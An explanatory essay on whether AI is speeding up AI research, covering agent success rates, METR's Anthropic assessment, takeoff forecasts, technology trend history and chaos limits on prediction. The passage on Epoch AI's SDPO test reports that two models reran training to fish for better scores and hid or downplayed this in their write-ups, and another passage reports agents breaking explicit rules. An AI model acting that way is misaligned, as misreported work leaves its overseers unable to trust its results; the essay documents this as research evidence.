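OpenAI also estimates how often its agents complete a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents reach 80% only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

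AI agents' success rate depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis.

OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could produce the upward trend even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If a quarter of the tasks are easy in March and three quarters are easy in October, the success rate rises from 22.5% to 47.5%, almost exactly the rise that OpenAI reports. A change in tasks could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more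 may give them harder work. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks would show whether they had improved.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in September that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI's charts that month left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the chart shows a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

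An agent with a 46% success rate is much less useful working alone than with a researcher who can spot its failures. If a project requires five such tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, an agent working alone completes all five about 2% of the time.

Claude models led 26% of model research and development at Anthropic in September, according to the company's own scale of automation levels. Anthropic decides what counts as leading, so the figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

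Both companies also still depend on people for ideas. OpenAI asked the researchers behind two recent models where the central ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the long first stage of training) credited all of the ideas to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, the same group described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all of their ideas to people. The interviews rely on memory and cover a few dozen people at most, but the change within two months is worth watching. One researcher had "no confidence" that people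 would keep their lead in ideas for long.

### Whole research projects

OpenAI's tasks are mostly work that a person has already defined. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when an agent runs a whole research project. They found two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so no model could have read them in training. An agent received the central question of each paper and had to investigate it and write up the results. The original authors then graded its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

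The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe agents that broke explicit rules about exploration time, how often to get feedback from an AI reviewer, and paper length. These are failures of research management more than of intelligence in the ordinary sense, and they resemble the lack of metacognition that *Cognitive Dark Matter* describes.

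The sample is tiny, at two papers. The graders also knew they were judging an AI's attempt at their own question, and may have marked down approaches that differed from their own. Kapoor and Narayanan are prominent sceptics about takeoff, but their coauthors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The team also recorded its predictions before the agents started, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

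The software around a model can also cause a bad result. *Evaluations and Measurement* gives an example from a different test, the ARC reasoning puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and 38.3% with software that kept the reasoning.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a numerical result, in which agents had to invent a better way to train a model. The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, to beat a strong existing method.

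On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for the slowdown. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no gain.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points above the method's true mean. The models' notes show they knew this. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. For a company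 that wants to automate research, this may be a worse problem than the low scores, because people then have to check everything.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. SDPO worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method don't. A human team with the same computing time and no knowledge of SDPO might well have scored close to zero too. The test shows that agents could not reliably produce a good new idea on demand, which is also true of nearly all researchers. But Epoch AI found that agents had trouble even when they didn't need a new idea. Newer models that had probably memorised the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of the original result, and so did Claude Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text.

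### From more research to faster progress

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scientific progress would speed up to match if agents multiplied the amount of research, because the number of scientists and papers has already grown enormously while progress, on most measures, has been steady or slowing. They call this the production-progress paradox, and compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

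*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by James Evans and colleagues, covers about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work. AI helps most where data is plentiful, so scientists who use it tend to crowd into the same fields. AI use may therefore benefit individual scientists' careers more than it benefits science as a whole.

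The study cannot prove that AI caused the difference, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Most of the papers also predate research agents. And a company, unlike science as a whole, has managers who can move people to neglected problems. The study is still a reason to distrust counts of output. Fortune reported that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but no one can tell from that number whether they learned more.

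It would be better to measure how fast the models themselves improve, which is what METR did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

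The main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on several models that Anthropic had not released. METR's overall judgement is that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

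Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and that it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, which need not mean twice the gain in ability.

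Anthropic also trained its models with more and more computing power, but this could explain why progress sped up after October 2025 only if training compute began growing faster, and METR is confident that it did not. Steady growth, such as quadrupling every year, would have contributed equally to progress before and after that date. However, companies also need computing power to run experiments and agents. If Anthropic's research sped up because the company ran far more agents, a further speed-up may depend on getting more chips.

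METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. The guess is based partly on the interviews and surveys, which are flawed. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive and their progress only doubled, then λ, which measures how much extra research labour helps in Jones's model, would be about 0.28. Doubling the research labour would speed up progress by only 21%. More likely, the staff exaggerate, or the gain applies to only some of their work and only to the last few months.

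METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that a computer or a model can grade, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, so the true speed-up could be smaller. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but it also suits a company that was about to sell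 shares. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on hidden evidence, so the redactions probably did not reverse the result, but the public has to trust METR's judgement.

In an August document, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

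METR's finding of a speed-up is compatible with the failures of agents working alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, with people still directing the work. An agent that would fail at a six-week project on its own can still save its user days of programming.

### Forecasts of an explosion

Others see the same evidence as a sign that an explosion is close. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down a lot. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates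 of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is just as alarmed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts METR's doubling several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and says that on a naive extrapolation, AI will be able to improve itself without people in less than a year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation levels and found that Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

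The most important support for these forecasts is that METR looked for limits on algorithms, data and computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and found no significant evidence of any. This counts against the argument that bottlenecks will soon end the acceleration. But METR has little confidence in its present view of the bottlenecks, because that view changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted the analysis.

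Todd's extrapolation is weaker because companies presumably automate the easiest work first. Going from 26% to 50% automation may therefore be much easier than going from 90% to 100%, and Amdahl's law implies that the last few per cent matter most to the overall speedup.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop is running away, because a one-off rise in k can double the pace even if the returns exponent is below 1. Some of Anthropic's growth rates may have risen again recently, but the evidence is too thin to show that the exponent is 1 or higher. The doubling doesn't refute Naam either, because Naam's estimate is of how much of each improvement comes back as further improvement.

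### Which predictions held up

Enthusiasts have forecast the pace of progress more accurately than cautious observers. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, both underestimated the speedup. Lambert's forecast of at least a year of rapid progress, with AI central to its own development, has held up well so far. However, the losses that he expects to slow progress have not yet appeared in METR's figures.

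The sceptics have been more accurate about autonomy. They expected AI's research judgement to lag behind its programming, and it does in every test described here. OpenAI's researchers complain that agents lack "research taste", and the agents in both outside studies failed at judging and managing their own work.

These results are going out of date quickly, though. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's headline figures come from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released at least two newer flagship models. In February, AI failed every task when an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, by October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on a wider collection of the organisation's everyday tasks. The tasks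 differed, so the comparison is rough, but the failures reported in July may not describe what AI could do in December.

Repeating the tests on newer models is not straightforward. Once a model has read about SDPO, Epoch AI can no longer test whether it would have invented the method. Each new round needs a human discovery too recent for the models to know, and shadow evaluations need authors who will share unpublished work and spend time grading a machine's version of it. METR has a similar problem with its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

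## Steady curves, S-curves and sudden jumps

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and progress can be extremely fast without one. If an AI's capability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but this growth would follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so extending the line from the first few months would predict the rest. If batteries had stored 1% more energy each year for decades and then stored 30% more overnight, that would be a discontinuity, even though the increase would be far smaller than the AI's.

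A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump, which would mainly remove the warning. Evidence that technologies usually improve smoothly therefore counts more against a surprise than against a fast takeoff.

### Forecasting a technology from its past

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. The general form of Wright's law is

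cost = aQ^(−b)

Q is the number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly producers learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%.

Under a generalised Moore's law, the cost instead falls by a steady percentage every year, however much anyone produces. The two laws are usually hard to tell apart. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 11% a year and both laws fit. Their predictions differ when the pace of production changes. If production began to double every six months, Wright's law would predict a fall of 36% a year, and Moore's law would still predict 11%. Under Wright's law, then, a surge of investment can make progress much faster without a jump or a new kind of discovery.

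Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the Moore version on 53 technologies. They took the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. In their model the logarithm of cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock whose effect never wears off. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and a forecaster estimates the average fall from m years of data, the error τ years ahead has a standard deviation of

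K√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from small errors in estimating the trend, which dominate in long forecasts. Suppose a cost has been falling by about 10% a year, K is 0.1 and the forecaster has five years of data. The best forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure will lie between 21% and 64%. For twenty years ahead, the forecast is 14% and the range is 5% to 37%.

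In practice, shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, which makes the forecast errors larger. But after Farmer and Lafond rescaled the errors, they followed the same distribution across very different technologies, so a forecaster can at least estimate how far to trust a forecast.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013. In the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% per year of the forecast, so looking twice as far ahead roughly quadruples the logarithmic error, ignoring the error at the start. Lafond, Farmer and others found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production mostly grows exponentially.

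These tests support extrapolating a trend with wide margins of error. But they were done on product costs, and none of those products could do research on its own successor.

### Jumps in the historical record

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), the research group AI Impacts collected suggested examples of abrupt progress, found measurements related to each, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. The group expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That would be 100 years of progress in 5, or a 95-year discontinuity.

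Ten events produced a jump that was clearly outside the earlier trend and equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. Because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, they treat 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress.

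Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, finds that several of the jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but none counted towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped although the aeroplanes had improved gradually, and someone tracking their speed and range could have predicted the jump. The first intercontinental missiles fit the same pattern.

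Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

In other cases, someone wanted something that nobody had paid for before. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, while the previous record that AI Impacts could find was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any size, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Measures closer to what people wanted from a technology jumped less.

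Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Grace's most useful finding for the takeoff debate is that jumps often mark the start of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. After a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the highest working temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

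The survey included two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress, though two is a small sample. The Atlantic flight suggests how smooth progress could still lead to an abrupt change. If a self-improvement loop needs several abilities before it can run without people, each could improve steadily for years, but the loop would start running on its own only when the slowest to develop became good enough. In AI research, the slowest at present seems to be judgement about what to try next, so progress in that ability would give more warning than progress in programming.

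### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Sceptics often say that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve, one that rises steeply and then levels off. The standard example is the logistic curve:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

Here y is the level reached, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when y is half of L, then slows towards zero.

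The table shows two such curves. Both start at 1 and double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 970 |

After three years the curves differ by only 6%, so a forecaster whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell them apart. A real forecaster would also have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, which makes the curves even easier to confuse. The sceptics are right that growth must level off, but the early part of the curve doesn't show at what level. Approaching a higher ceiling also takes surprisingly little extra time. The lower curve reaches half its ceiling after 6.6 years and the upper one after 10.

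Test scores can also level off while the ability being tested keeps improving. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that progress is running into diminishing returns because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development grew almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also presents a chart of smooth progress with no sign of acceleration. The curve was calculated from the growth of computing power, using a formula that converts computing power into performance, so it would have been smooth whether or not AI had begun to speed up its own development.

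Fast growth can outlast any one S-curve if a new method takes over as the old one levels off. OpenAI's pretraining figures, which measure how well each model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, may show this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. In the flat years, the company's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models, so anyone who watched only pretraining would have thought progress had stopped. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unfamiliar text to test on.

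### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers thought they had found real jumps in what language models can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. If abilities appear like this, a company might train a slightly larger model and find that it can do something nobody had prepared for.

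Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and successively larger models get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of the time. If only a perfect answer counts, they score 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 82%. Accuracy per digit rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic became smooth. On a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also produced such jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

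This undermines the claim that something abrupt happened inside the models. It is less reassuring about consequences, because real tasks often give little or no credit for work that is almost right. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that is 98% correct may not run. Partial credit helps a forecaster only if someone has worked out beforehand what should earn it.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell think both sides were using the wrong word. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they point out that in complexity science, emergence occurs when a system of many parts comes to have a simpler description that works by itself, and has little to do with surprise. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure, ignoring the individual molecules. By this standard, a higher score is not evidence of emergence.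 Researchers would have to look inside the model and show that it had replaced a mass of detail with something more compact.

Two models might add equally well, one because it has memorised millions of sums and the other because it has learned a procedure for carrying digits. Only the second would have an emergent ability in this sense. It might have learned the procedure gradually, and the first might have improved suddenly, so emergence and discontinuity are separate questions. The stricter definition is little help in predicting when a takeoff would happen, but it does help predict how well an ability will generalise, because a procedure for carrying digits works on sums of any length, while memorised sums are no help with unfamiliar ones.

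### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI avoids some of these problems by combining many tasks of different difficulty. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the estimates:

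| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, as Williams notes. Annual growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. It predicts a slower pace once that kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, which would make the recent burst one S-curve among several.

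According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, the old trend at the start of 2026 pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She soon found even her own recent forecasts much too conservative. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours.

Lee wonders whether the steepening is real. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little indication of its upper limit, and the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. But even if the true figure was 5 hours, the horizon would have doubled about every five months since o1, faster than the old trend.

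Two reanalyses also suggest that the steepening is real. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some estimates rest on very few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors. The horizons moved by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made most of the easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was growing more slowly, so it cannot explain the faster growth that followed.

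The horizon's meaning outside the test is much less certain. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR measured human times on a small, biased sample. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that success half the time is a low standard.

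At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls to three or four hours. Horizons on real work are shorter still, at about 15 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a figure of 9 minutes for Google and calculates that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. The gap between benchmarks and real work is narrower at METR's usual standard of 50% success, which agents at OpenAI nearly reach on tasks of two to four hours. The tasks and models differ, so neither comparison is exact, but a 16-hour horizon clearly does not mean that a company can leave an agent alone for two working days.

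METR's newest update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with checkable answers continues to be exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models can therefore improve quickly on checkable tasks while remaining much weaker at the judgement a self-improving system would need, and nobody yet has a long enough record of that judgement to say how fast it is improving.

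### Acceleration without a jump

Recent progress looks like acceleration rather than a jump. Going from 3-hour tasks with GPT-5 to 16-hour tasks with Mythos Preview would have taken about 17 months at the old rate, and it took well under a year. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. On a trend that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold increase, which would take a model from 3-hour tasks to tasks of more than 200 working years. On a trend this steep, even the arrival of superintelligence might not count as a discontinuity, so a smooth curve is little reassurance.

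Some apparent jumps also come from what companies choose to release. Mowshowitz concedes that, based only on the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With the unreleased models included, the chart shows a steeper slope instead of a single jump.

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or just bigger budgets, and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. METR credits AI itself with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but Naam cites work by Imas and Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so fast, but the fast pace could last longer if AI is the main cause.

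Institutions face the same difficulty either way. Suppose a law takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement and is written for agents that can complete two-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, agents will be able to complete tasks of about 22 hours by the time the law is enforced. If it doubles every four months, the figure will be 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Legislators could have read both figures off a chart, but they would still have had to write rules for systems that nobody had used.

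Independent auditing is an example. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), auditing requirements are slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress, and until they exist, outside evaluators see only what companies allow. Evidence also arrives late. METR published its assessment of Anthropic about 13 months after the acceleration began. With a doubling time of four months, the length of task that models can complete grows more than eightfold in that time.

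## Limits on predicting and controlling a complex world

An AI could surpass every human researcher and still have little power over events. To gain Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", it would have to foresee the effects of its actions, or correct them quickly when they went wrong. Some critics use chaos theory to argue that no mind could predict far enough ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people with good tools already perform close to the limit at some of the tasks that would matter most.

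### How quickly a forecast fails

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows at rate λ, and a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 degrees, which takes five days. Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate would allow only about ten more doublings, extending the forecast to about 15 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to about 25. A more intelligent forecaster would face the same problem, because no calculation can recover information the instruments didn't record.

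In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that chaos puts a low ceiling on some abilities, even for a mind with unlimited computing power. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

The weather may be even less predictable than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that fluids with motion on many scales can be predicted only a limited time ahead, no matter how much measurements improve. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and smaller eddies turn over faster, so errors in them grow faster too. In the paper's scaling, an eddy half as large takes 63% as long to turn over.

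Suppose the largest eddies take five days to turn over, and an error at one size takes one turnover to spoil the forecast at the next size up. Measuring only the largest eddies gives a five-day forecast. Measuring eddies half as large adds 3.1 days, the next halving adds 2.0, and the total never exceeds 13.5 days however many halvings follow. This reverses Solomonoff's arithmetic of ever-shorter doublings, because infinitely many improvements in measurement add only a finite amount of time to the forecast. Published estimates of the real limit range from 7 to about 14 days, according to *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019).

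### What AI has done for weather forecasting

AI has made weather forecasts much better within the limit Lorenz described. Google DeepMind reports in *WeatherNext* (2026) that its three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which it equates with about a decade of progress. The forecasts run to 15 days, so they do not disprove Lorenz's limit.

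The model also produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm. Nobody can know which will happen, but city officials can decide whether to evacuate if they know that hurricane-force winds arrive in 300 of them. In a chaotic system, it is often possible to estimate useful odds much further ahead than to make a single precise forecast.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit more directly. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, compared its forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%. For a smaller set of dates that they optimised over a longer period, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

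No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim meant it to show that starting states exist from which a month-long forecast works. But when they ran a second model, Pangu-Weather, from their adjusted starting states, its error fell by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at that point. Some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

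Vonich and Hakim tested this in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), by leaving the starting state alone and adjusting GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting only the starting state. If two different corrections work about equally well, success with one does not show that it fixed the real mistake. A separate correction for each day reduced the error by 87%, but it also had more freedom to fit the known answers. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit. The two-week horizon may still turn out to be too short, but these experiments cannot settle it.

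### Getting more out of the same data

Benthall argues that hardware and data limit what an AI can gain by rewriting its own software, and his argument does not depend on chaos. He treats hacking and social manipulation as partly problems of prediction, so the limit would also apply to these skills, which an AI might use to gain power.

A statistician who knows nothing about a coin except the results of 100 tosses will typically misjudge its chance of heads by up to about five percentage points. A superintelligence could do no better with the same tosses, and would need 400 to halve the error. More data does not always help, since a poll of a million unrepresentative voters can make a forecast worse. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

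The cyclone forecasts support him in part. Google DeepMind's model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, which no amount of thought could have replaced. But the data already existed, and a better method still gained a day of lead time. Forecasters were well short of the limit of prediction, even with excellent data and decades of expert work.

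### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them. People can limit a system's power by restricting its access, monitoring and auditing it, and building in circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

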